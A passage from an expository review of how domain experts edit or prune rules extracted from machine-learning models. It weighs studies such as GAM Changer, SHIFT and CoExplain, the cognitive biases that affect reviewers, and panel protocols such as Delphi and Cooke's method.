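| Breathing rate | Risk fluctuates above the normal rate | Make it rise throughout, but keep a plateau | The plateau fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment |
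| Blood pressure | Risk falls at very low pressures | Raise it to the neighbouring score | Such readings are probably errors, but a false alarm is safer than a missed case |

The reasons differ greatly in kind. The reason for editing the dip at 103 °F resembles the asthma case, since the physician has an idea of how past treatment could have produced the pattern. The reason for the blood pressure edit is a judgement about which errors are worse. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might edit in the opposite direction. The reason "no physiological explanation" is much weaker, because the argument for the expert was that experts know why a pattern occurred, and here the physician didn't know. Chance may well explain the pattern where data are scarce, as at the lowest blood pressures, which only 19 of 5,000 children had. But that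 is a statistical argument, and more data would test it better than medical knowledge would.

Wang and colleagues give no score for the edited sepsis model, so the effect of the edits on its accuracy is unclear. The only accuracy change they report is for the pneumonia model, which a researcher edited while talking to a physician. That model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised it to that of patients slightly younger than 100. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two extra false alarms in a sample of 5,000. The team also set the effect of asthma to zero. Wang and colleagues call this edit conservative because it still gives asthma patients only an average risk.

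They regard accuracy on past data as a secondary measure and planned to monitor the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. The asthma case supports this view, because keeping the harmful pattern improves accuracy on past data. But if past accuracy is a poor test, there is no evidence yet on whether the sepsis edits would help children.

GAM Changer has several safeguards:

- It recalculates accuracy after each edit, for everyone, for the patients in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women.
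- It shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. The edit for patients over 100, for instance, mostly affected women.
- Users can undo any edit. The tool logs each one with the time and a note, where the user can give a reason.
- Users must confirm all edits before they can save the model.

In both medical examples the live scores came from training cases, so the team could not have used them to tell whether it was overfitting by hand. One participant in the HEIDL study probably did overfit this way. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the safeguards cannot rule out biased or malicious edits.

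Seven data scientists, four of them from finance, tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and two had to remove them because lenders must explain refusals to applicants. The loan model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five participants said this made sense, as these applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because other features already covered inexperience and the other because he or she did not want to penalize people for having no debt. Another would not change the scores without asking finance experts, and a fourth left them unchanged. The log would record all of these reasons, but someone would still have to choose between them.

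### Correcting a language model's decisions

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for decisions by language models, gives experts similar control. The language model first lists yes-or-no factors that matter to a decision, such as stable employment for a loan. A program then prompts it to rate how likely the outcome is for up to 256 combinations of factors, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and uses the ratings to estimate a weight for each factor and each pair of factors. For a new case, the language model identifies which factors apply, and the weights determine the probability.

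An expert can remove a factor by setting its weights to zero. In the paper's loan example, removing credit history raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Telling a language model to ignore a factor is much less reliable. When the researchers did this, the factor's influence fell by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and the method.

The user study used 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of five data sets. Experts looked for irrelevant or missing factors and flagged 18% of factors on average. Their edits corrected 38 of the 100 errors. When a language model that reasoned step by step was given the same advice in words, it corrected 12. This is good evidence that editing weights puts an expert's advice into effect better than giving it in words.

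The 38% correction rate does not show that the experts made the system more accurate, because the sample contained only errors and so had no right answers that the edits could make wrong. Each decision has only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have corrected about 50 of the 100 errors, but it would also have made about half of the right answers wrong. IDEA's best average accuracy is 78.6%, or 786 right answers and 214 wrong ones in 1,000 cases. Correcting 38% of those errors would gain about 81 cases, so the edits would improve overall accuracy only if they made fewer than 81 of the 786 right answers wrong, or about one in ten. He and colleagues do not report how many right answers the edits made wrong.

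In the same paper, three credit analysts listed the factors they would consider for a loan without seeing the language model's list. They named nine and the model listed seven, with six in common. The model's list lacked the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these improved accuracy on a standard set of 1,000 loan applications by 2.3%. The analysts clearly knew something the model had left out, but the result involves adding factors and provides little evidence about deleting them.

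### Alert rules and X-ray filters

Two clinical studies had doctors edit rules. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) aimed to warn of unplanned consultations and hospital stays, using smartphone diary entries from 214 cancer patients. They first asked an expert to write alert conditions unaided, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough. The expert's conditions detected none of the 54 unplanned consultations and hospital stays.

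A rule learner did somewhat better. The researchers set it to count a missed event as ten times worse than a false alarm. On held-out patients, its rules caught 6 of the 32 diary entries that should have raised an alarm, and raised 122 false alarms. Under the researchers' own weighting, that gave a total weighted error of 382, worse than the 320 for never raising an alarm.

Two oncologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then reviewed seven rules learned from the full data and found six of them reasonable. They wanted one rule, about low well-being, to require nausea, fatigue or pain as well. For rules about fever and pain, they suggested a blood test for infection before calling the patient in. Trojan and colleagues could test only one of the changes, an added condition, which raised precision and lowered recall. They cite earlier work on expert-augmented machine learning for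 the claim that such edits carry over better to new patients. Their own study suggests that doctors find it easier to improve a rule than to write one, and that they can propose responses, such as the blood test, that a program could hardly learn from so few events.

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, extracted rules from a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Each condition in the rules is a filter, a small pattern detector inside the network that counts as on or off depending on how strongly it responds to an image. The first set of rules used five filters, and an experienced medical professional rejected three. Two of the three responded to the area around the right collarbone, although the fluid normally collects lower down, and the third matched no part of the body. Two filters for the areas where the airways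 and blood vessels enter the lungs replaced them.

| | Original rules | Edited rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fluid cases found | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Share of healthy cases cleared | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Fidelity to the network | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The gain is tiny. The figures fit a set of 200 healthy and 200 diseased images, the size of the training set, so the gain probably amounts to one healthy X-ray that the network had already seen. The study does show that the expert could make the rules more sensible without reducing accuracy.

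The study by Ngan and colleagues also warns against treating what a doctor can't interpret as irrelevant. The researchers could not link 81% of the network's filters to any part of the body. With only those filters switched on, the network still reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the full network. They conclude that these filters still contain relevant information.

### Removing features inside a language model

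None of the studies described so far tested an expert's cuts on data where the suspect pattern no longer held. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did so with SHIFT, a method that removes internal features of a model instead of written rules. A program breaks the activity inside a small language model into features that respond to fairly narrow things, then estimates how much setting each one to zero would change the model's answer. A person looks at the most influential features and removes those that should not matter for the task.

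The classifier's task was to identify a person's profession, such as professor or nurse. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the data could not show which of the two the classifier was meant to learn. The researchers then tested it on balanced data, where gender and profession were unrelated.

| | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
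| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After a person removed features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After the cuts, its answers had little to do with gender. Retraining did not bring the pattern back, although refitting a model can do so when correlated variables remain in it.

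This is the clearest support for the view that a person can fix what the training data cannot. However, the researchers had created the misleading link themselves, and it takes no expertise to see that gender should not decide who is a nurse. The asthma rule was harder to judge, because someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, presents SHIFT as a way to reduce reliance on spurious correlations but adds no new test of it.

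### Reasons that others can check

If an expert is allowed to overrule the scores, the decision is only as sound as the expert's reason for it. Other people can judge that reason if the expert states it and it implies something they can look up. For example, the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule implies that asthma patients went to intensive care more often than others, which admission records could confirm. The engineer who deletes a rule about a site code can say what was different about that hall, and a colleague can check that against the hall's maintenance log.

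Caruana and colleagues treat several of their own suspicions in this way. They would remove the terms for chest pain and lung disease only if further investigation showed that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at age 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, and the researchers suggest training on another sample to see if the jump persists. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Normal heart rates had apparently been recorded as zero.

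A colleague cannot check a reason such as "this makes no medical sense" against any source. The expert may still be right, but the decision then rests on plausibility, where cognitive biases can do the most damage. A doctor could have deleted the asthma rule simply because it contradicted the textbook, and that would have been the correct edit for an admissions model. But the doctor would not have learned that good care can make a dangerous condition look harmless. This explanation made Caruana and colleagues suspicious of how the model treated chest pain and lung disease.

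## The view that a single expert's judgement adds errors of its own

An expert can judge whether a rule sounds right even if she has no way of finding out why the pattern occurred. On this view, much pruning is only that kind of judgement. The expert compares each rule with what she already believes, keeps the rules that agree and deletes the ones that don't. Her beliefs are often correct, but when they are wrong, she deletes true rules that contradict them and keeps false rules that fit them.

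### Two kinds of pruning error

Suppose a program extracts 100 rules, 80 sound and 20 spurious. The expert can't tell which are which, so she deletes the 26 that surprise her.

| | Surprising, so deleted | Familiar, so kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Spurious | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The review cuts the share of spurious rules from 20% to 8% (6 of 74), whereas deleting 26 rules at random would have left it at about 20%. Each deletion was also reasonable, because a surprising rule was slightly more likely to be spurious than sound. But she deleted 12 sound rules, the only ones she would have learned something from. The 74 that remain, including the six false ones, only confirm what she already believed.

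The balance depends on how many spurious rules the list contained. If only five of the 100 rules were spurious and she deleted the same shares as before (70% of the spurious rules and 15% of the sound ones), she would remove about four spurious rules and 14 sound ones, so roughly four in five of her deletions would be mistakes.

Keeping a spurious rule is also an easier error to notice than deleting a sound one. A spurious rule in an alarm system raises false alarms, and sooner or later someone asks why. A deleted rule raises no alarms, so if a fault gets through, nothing links the fault to the deletion unless somebody kept a record of it.

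These figures are invented. Real ones would have to come from experiments that plant known errors among the rules.

### Four biases in reading rules

Most of the case against relying on a single expert comes from general psychology. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, discuss 20 biases that could distort how people read rules. They acknowledge that they relied mostly on their own experience in machine learning to relate each bias to rules, because there was hardly any research to draw on.

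Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested some of these effects on actual rules. They collected 2,958 judgements from 390 paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. About two thirds of the judgements compared two rules, and the rest rated single features or conditions. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and traffic accidents. In most pairs, the two rules had similar coverage and precision but differed in length, and the workers said which one they found more plausible. (The paper defines plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a rule, which is slightly broader than agreement with prior belief.)

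None of the workers took part as experts. The researchers deliberately chose topics that people could follow without being able to tell whether a rule was true. The results therefore show what makes a rule convincing to readers who have little other basis for judging it.

The table gives the correlation between each property and the workers' preference, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Only the values of 0.20 and above are statistically significant.

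| Property of the rule | Mushrooms | Cities | Films | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conditions | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| More conditions, after a test on the meaning of "and" | 0.28 | −0.03 | – | – |
| Higher precision, when shown | – | – | 0.24 | – |
| Higher coverage, when shown | – | – | −0.08 | – |

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount evidence against it. A related habit is to test an idea only on cases that should confirm it. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other sequences, and he told them whether each one fit. The rule was that the numbers rise. People who suspect a narrower rule tend to propose sequences that fit their guess, such as 3, 5, 7, and they become more confident in it each time they are told that a sequence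 fits.

Similarly, an engineer who believes that heat ruins pumps may remember the hot pumps that failed and forget the hot pumps that kept running. When a list contains rules that contradict each other, Kliegr and colleagues expect analysts to pick the ones that fit their hypothesis. This bias matters most for pruning, but neither paper measured it on rules.

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, yet 85% of people chose the second. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and the longer description resembles Linda more. Some people also misread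 "and". In one experiment, about a quarter took it to combine two groups, as in "he invited friends and colleagues", so adding a condition seemed to include more people.

The parallel with rules is inexact because an extra condition can raise a rule's precision, so preferring a longer rule is often right. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' first experiment, however, the longer rules were no better, yet workers still preferred them for mushrooms and cities. For cities, this preference disappeared among workers who had to pass a test on the meaning of "and". That suggests the preference came from misreading "and", but the test may also have selected more careful people, since 31% of workers failed the entry quiz that included it, compared with 11% for the original quiz.

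A little evidence suggests that people who know a subject also like longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a display that weighed every feature for and against the diagnosis. In another study they cite, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and harder when they didn't. This preference need not be a fallacy. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" identifies elephants well but gives very little information about them, and a doctor may want more detail.

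*Neglect of sample size* means judging a percentage without considering how many cases it is based on. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more, but only 22% of people chose it. The others apparently compared 60% with the usual share of boys and ignored the number of births.

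Kliegr and colleagues' example, restated in whole numbers, is a choice between a rule that is right for 80 of 100 films and one that is right for nine of ten. The second rule has the higher precision, but a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from 60% to 98%, against 71% to 87% for the first. The risk of mistaking luck for precision grows when software tries many rules. If 1,000 worthless rules each cover ten cases and have a 50% chance of being right on each case, the chance that a given rule gets at least nine right is $11/2^{10}$, or about 1.1%. So about 11 of them will appear to have a precision of 90% or more.

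When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed workers the precision and coverage of film rules in 32 pairs, the workers favoured rules with higher precision, and coverage had no measurable effect on their preferences. One pair compared a rule that was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) with one that was right for 29 of 55 (53%), a difference that is meaningless when the second rule covers only 55 films. The display already gave counts next to the percentages, so adding counts is evidently not enough to make people consider coverage, although Kliegr and colleagues recommend it because people reason better with counts than with percentages.

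Expertise may not help much here. Kliegr and colleagues cite research that found the same neglect in psychologists who knew statistics. They also point out that rule learners tend to favour narrow rules that do well on a few cases. A reviewer who also favours such rules will not correct this bias.

People can also rely on *recognition* instead of evidence. Asked which of two cities is larger, they tend to name the one they have heard of. This often works, but it fails when they choose Hong Kong over Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. A reviewer might likewise trust a rule because it mentions a familiar measurement. Fürnkranz and colleagues used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how familiar each condition was, but found no significant relation between familiarity and plausibility.

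The study did find that one convincing condition can make people prefer a whole rule. In a separate task, workers rated how strongly single conditions influence the outcome. For cities and films, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the highest-rated condition (correlations of 0.31 and 0.22), but there was no such effect for traffic. A spurious condition might therefore pass review because it appears in the same rule as a sensible one.

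### CoExplain: what students' edits did to a model

Choosing the more plausible of two rules does no harm by itself. Chen and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy changes when people rewrite its rules. Their system, CoExplain, translates a neural network into a decision tree that people can edit, and back.

To turn the network into a tree, CoExplain fits the tree to the network's predictions, as TREPAN does. The trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases. To turn an edited tree back into a network, CoExplain builds the network from the tree's parts:

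1. Each test in the tree, such as "cholesterol is at least 240", becomes a pair of units. One responds if the test is true and the other if it is false.
2. A path that requires two tests becomes a unit that computes $\max(0,\, p+q-1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the responses for the two tests. The result is 1 only if both are 1, so the unit works as an "and".
3. All paths that end in the same prediction feed one output unit, which computes $\min(1,\, p_1+p_2+\dots)$ and works as an "or".

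The first layer stores each threshold as a single number, and ordinary training can adjust it. A user can therefore ask CoExplain to improve only the thresholds, and can lock any that should stay. A user can also let it reorganise the whole tree. It then trains all the connections, including spare ones that start at zero, and extracts a new tree. This training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$$

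Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ measures errors on the training data and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}$ measures disagreement with the predictions of the user's rules. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ keeps the new tree close to the user's, with distance measured in edits. The user sets $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders to control how far the new tree can depart from the user's rules.

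Chen and colleagues tried the system on 43 university students from 18 subjects. Fifteen could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help. Each student worked on three tasks, predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features.

| | Rules read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with machine help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's own kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
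| Accuracy on the data behind the students' guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final rules from the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Time spent editing | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Chen and colleagues deliberately gave the students guidelines that conflicted with the model's training data, so the drop from 78.9% to 59.8% does not prove that people make models worse. They split the income and heart data by sex and the house data by the age of the house, then trained the model on one part and gave the students guideline rules learned from the other. A student who followed guidelines about one sex was likely to do badly on data about the other. On the data used to learn the guidelines, the edited models did better than the original, although the overall difference between the groups on this measure was not statistically significant.

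The drop therefore mainly reflects a mismatch between what the students had been told and the model's training data, and it isn't an estimate of expert error in general. The same mismatch can arise in real reviews, for example when a specialist who sees only severe cases edits a model for general practice, but the study provides no evidence of how often this happens.

Some of the loss seems to come from the students' editing. Students who had machine help worked from the same guidelines, yet their models were more accurate than the hand-edited ones on both kinds of data. The built-in conflict can't explain that, since it forces a choice between accuracy on one kind and accuracy on the other. The students who edited by hand apparently had trouble turning what they knew into accurate rules.

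An earlier study in the same paper bears more directly on the argument about plausibility. Fourteen students could see how accurate their rules were and had guideline rules that scored higher, but most still preferred rules that followed their own logic. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic".

Editing greatly improved understanding. Chen and colleagues asked the students to guess what the model would predict for a new case, first without seeing the rules and then while seeing them.

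| Share of guesses that matched the model | Rules read-only | Edited by hand | Edited with machine help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to active learning, because people better understand what they have produced themselves. Another, simpler reason is that the students who edited were predicting a model that now followed their own rules, while the others were predicting one that followed rules that weren't theirs. The gains don't show that the editors learned more about the original model.

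Machine help can lead to the opposite error, deferring too much to the model. The students accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. One who had expected age to matter saw that the machine gave it little weight and concluded that age "isn't a strong factor". The student may have learned from a surprising rule, or may have deferred to a model trained on only part of the data.

### Do professionals share these biases?

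Supporting this view requires evidence about professionals, because students and online workers are not domain experts. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. It also cites studies in which clinicians showed confirmation bias, overconfidence and too much trust in automated advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a mock AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis.

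That result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because agreement is a reason for trust. Suppose a clinician and a model each choose the right one of two diagnoses in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they will be right 94% of the time. Trusting advice more when it matches one's own opinion is a mistake only if the extra trust is more than the agreement justifies.

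However, the expert's errors and the model's are often correlated. A model trained on doctors' past decisions picks up their habits, so its agreement with a doctor adds little evidence that a rule is right. A familiar rule may seem right to an expert only because she and the model learned from the same practice.

Agreement between an expert and a machine does most harm when both are wrong in the same way. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to study this case. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate, and did half of the work under time pressure. The same design would suit a study of how experts review extracted rules. Experts could write down what they expect about a condition before they see the rule, and researchers could vary whether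 the rule is true and whether it matches what the expert wrote.

Experts also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. Their overall confidence rose at each stage. Among those who found the explanation helpful, some became more confident after seeing it and others less, which suggests that they were using it to judge how far to rely on their estimate. The other clinicians' confidence hardly changed.

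These experiments concern advice or explanations for individual cases. None had professionals prune a list of rules, so the claim that confirmation bias distorts experts' pruning is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

### The reply from defenders of expert review

Defenders of expert review can argue that the experiments on rules by Fürnkranz and colleagues could hardly show what an expert adds, because the researchers chose topics on which their workers could not tell true rules from false ones. A cardiologist who reads a rule about blood pressure has evidence beyond its wording. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* itself cites research showing that experts filter out irrelevant information better than novices and make fewer errors.

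They can also argue that the shortcuts usually work. Kliegr and colleagues describe the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that biases often come from using a good shortcut in the wrong setting. Familiar cities are usually larger than unfamiliar ones, and testing an idea on cases that should confirm it can be a very good strategy under realistic conditions. An expert's surprise is evidence too, because it reflects many cases that are not in the data, so it makes sense to demand more support for a surprising rule than for a familiar one.

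When several rules divide the data in almost the same way, an expert can keep the one that makes sense to her without losing accuracy. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of rules about unemployment in French regions. These rules can separate mainland France from its overseas regions by latitude and longitude, by population and area, or by an odder combination such as latitude and population.

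This reply works well against the claim that experts can judge only plausibility, but less well against confirmation bias. Kliegr and colleagues cite research in which the tendency to favour one's own side was unrelated to general intelligence, and another study in which it was stronger in people who thought that a good argument is one that facts can prove. They suspect that many data analysts hold this view. An expert's surprise is useful evidence only if she weighs it against the rule's record. If she deletes every rule that surprises her, she will reject surprising rules however strong their support.

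### Safeguards for a lone reviewer

The best-known safeguard is blind review, in which the expert records her judgement before she sees the model's estimate or the rule's score. This prevents the model from shaping her opinion, but it doesn't correct for the beliefs she already holds. The mental-health professionals had made their diagnoses before they saw the advice, and they still favoured the advice that matched. A panel can help reduce this bias if its members start from different beliefs.

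Some evidence from outside machine learning supports asking a reviewer to argue against herself. In one experiment that Kliegr and colleagues cite, telling people to look for evidence on both sides reduced one-sided arguments from 50% to 27.5%. In another, considering the opposite view and taking notes both worked better than training people about the bias. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that software should show the expert any rules that conflict with the one she is judging, group near-duplicates so that repetition does not make them more believable, and ask for a written reason. They caution that the evidence for such remedies is mixed, even within psychology.

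Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a similarly mixed result in *Confirmation bias*, where people checked the answers of an AI model they knew to be right most of the time. In the first of two studies, showing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but none of the methods tested improved accuracy overall. This suggests that prompting an expert to doubt familiar rules might expose some of the false ones without improving the pruned list as a whole.

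The expert could also postpone the decision on surprising rules. Kliegr and colleagues recommend letting analysts revise their selection later, because slowing down reduces confirmation bias. In the example with 100 rules, she could set the 26 surprising ones aside and have a program record how often each would have been right on new cases, without letting them raise alarms. With enough cases from the place where the rules will be used, she could tell many of the 12 sound rules from the 14 spurious ones. Cases from the plant that supplied the training data would not be enough, for the same reason as with the site-code rule.

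## The view that several experts should judge under a fixed protocol

Schlegel and colleagues recommend that several people verify the specification together in the last step of ModelSpeX, partly to gather suggestions and partly to limit the bias of any single expert. They also expect different users to end up with different rule sets, and regard this as an advantage because comparing the sets can start a discussion and show where the problem itself is ambiguous.

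In the earlier example, deleting the site-code rule was right for the second plant but wrong for the first. If an engineer from each plant reviews the rule, their disagreement will suggest that the company should use it only at the first. A single reviewer could easily miss this, and a vote would hide their disagreement.

Schlegel and colleagues don't specify how many people should take part, what each may see, or how they should settle disagreements. A protocol fixes these details in advance. Without one, a group that goes through a list of rules in a meeting may adopt the opinion of whoever speaks first.

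### What averaging can remove

Suppose that experts rate on a numerical scale how reliable each rule will be. They share a bias $b$, such as a tendency to rate rules half a point too high. Each expert's ratings also scatter around that bias with a standard deviation of $s$, and the scatter of any two experts has a correlation of $r$. If $n$ experts rate a rule, the expected squared error of their mean is

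$$b^2 + s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. For $b = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the formula gives these errors:

| Experts | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 |

Averaging the ratings of three experts removes two thirds of the error that a panel can remove, and averaging five removes 80%. Going from five experts to fifteen gains little. The panels of 15 and 25 clinicians that have rated extracted rules were therefore probably larger than averaging alone requires.

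Choosing experts who make different mistakes helps more than adding experts. If the correlation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, five experts would have an error of 0.57, slightly less than that of fifteen experts at the higher correlation, but the shared bias would remain in full.

A majority vote can correct errors that experts make individually, but it can make a shared error worse. If each expert independently has a 70% chance of recognising a spurious rule, most of a panel of five will recognise it 84% of the time. But if the rule fits something the whole profession was taught to believe, each expert might have only a 40% chance. Most of a panel of five would then recognise it 32% of the time, and most of a panel of fifteen only 21%.

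### The parts of a protocol

Each part of a good protocol guards against a particular error:

| Part of the protocol | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Experts score the rules alone before any discussion | The group follows its first or most senior speaker |
| Experts do not see the model's estimate, the rule's score or who edited it | They judge the source or the score instead of the rule |
| Each expert gets the rules in a different random order | Tiredness and comparison with the previous rule affect the same rules for everyone |
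| The organisers plant some false rules | Reviewers approve nearly everything |
| Experts write down a reason for each deletion | They delete rules only because they are unfamiliar |
| Experts come from different sites and roles | Everyone shares the same local habits |
| The final test uses held-out data that no editor has seen | Editors fit the rules to the visible score |

Blinding and random ordering take little effort. In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, two anesthesiologists checked a language model's reasons for its ratings of 40 surgical patients' health. They saw each patient's clinical notes and the model's reasons, in random order, but not the rating or the model's identity.

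Blinding has a drawback for rules, however, because a reviewer who can't see how often a surprising rule has been right can't weigh that record properly. One solution is to have experts score each rule blind, then show them its coverage and precision and let them change the score. If the organisers keep both scores, they can also see how much the record influenced each expert.

A high approval rate can be interpreted only if the review includes *planted false rules*. *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* describes a survey in which nine laboratory staff judged explanations for 18 images. On average they agreed with 96.9% of the explanations, and nobody rejected more than one. The explanations may have been excellent, but staff who approved everything out of politeness would have produced much the same figure, and the survey's description mentions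 no deliberately wrong explanations that would help distinguish the two cases.

Planting only a few false rules gives a rough measure of an expert's catch rate. An expert who catches seven out of ten has a rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The organisers should also include some rules they know to be sound, because an expert who deletes everything will catch every false rule.

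A record of edits lets outsiders check what the panel did. *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System* (Baum, Herbold and Schneider, 2018) describes software that kept such a record. It searched 730,674 records from a software company for rules about which code changes programmers could skip when reviewing each other's code. An expert could reject a single rule or a whole pattern, such as every rule that used a certain feature, and the search would stop producing such rules. Rules the expert accepted appeared in every later rule set. The expert could undo either decision.

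These decisions steer the search, so the final rules depend on who the expert is. Baum and colleagues therefore log every action with its time, settings and result, along with the starting values of the program's random-number generators. They note that the outcome is still subjective, but that independent researchers can at least analyse it. The log records what the expert did and when, but not why, so a panel would also need written reasons.

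The last part of the protocol only works if the panel uses the held-out data once. If the experts see the test score, edit the rules again, and repeat the test, they are fitting the rules to the test data.

### Delphi, Cooke's method and the four-step procedure

Other fields have used formal procedures for expert panels for decades. The best known is *Delphi*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In a review of rules it would work like this:

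1. Each expert rates the rules privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons without names.
3. The experts rate the rules again and may change their minds.
4. The process repeats until the ratings settle, and the facilitator reports the median or mean.

Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague and to change one's mind. But people may move towards the majority without good reason. In an early exercise that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest and by the end about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the final estimates were closer to the truth.

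Delphi did fairly well in studies where researchers could check the answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, counted 12 studies in which it was more accurate than a simple average of independent first answers, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about specialists.

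Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. One score measures whether the true values fall inside the ranges, and on each side of the middle estimates, as often as they should. Another measures how narrow the ranges are. The method multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, which can be zero if the ranges miss too often. In a review of rules, the test questions could be about how often certain rules were right on data that only the organisers have.

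Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. They set Cooke's weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines both scores, because they gave narrower ranges. With equal weights, the share of true values that fell in each range was closer to the expected share.

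The third procedure is called "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", usually shortened to IDEA. It is unrelated to the 2026 framework of that name for decisions by language models. Experts first look into the question and give a private estimate with a range. They then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss the differences, which often reveals that they understood the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The experts talk to each other directly, unlike in classic Delphi, and they don't have to agree.

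Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants randomly assigned to eight groups. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This procedure seems the best fit for reviewing rules, because conditions such as "high load" can easily mean different things to different engineers. But all these tests concerned numerical estimates or factual questions, and deciding whether to keep a rule may work differently.

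### Measuring agreement

Panels need a measure of how far their members agree, and the plain percentage can be misleading. Suppose two experts review the same 100 rules:

| | B keeps | B deletes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| A deletes | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

They agree on 80 rules. But both keep most of the list, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

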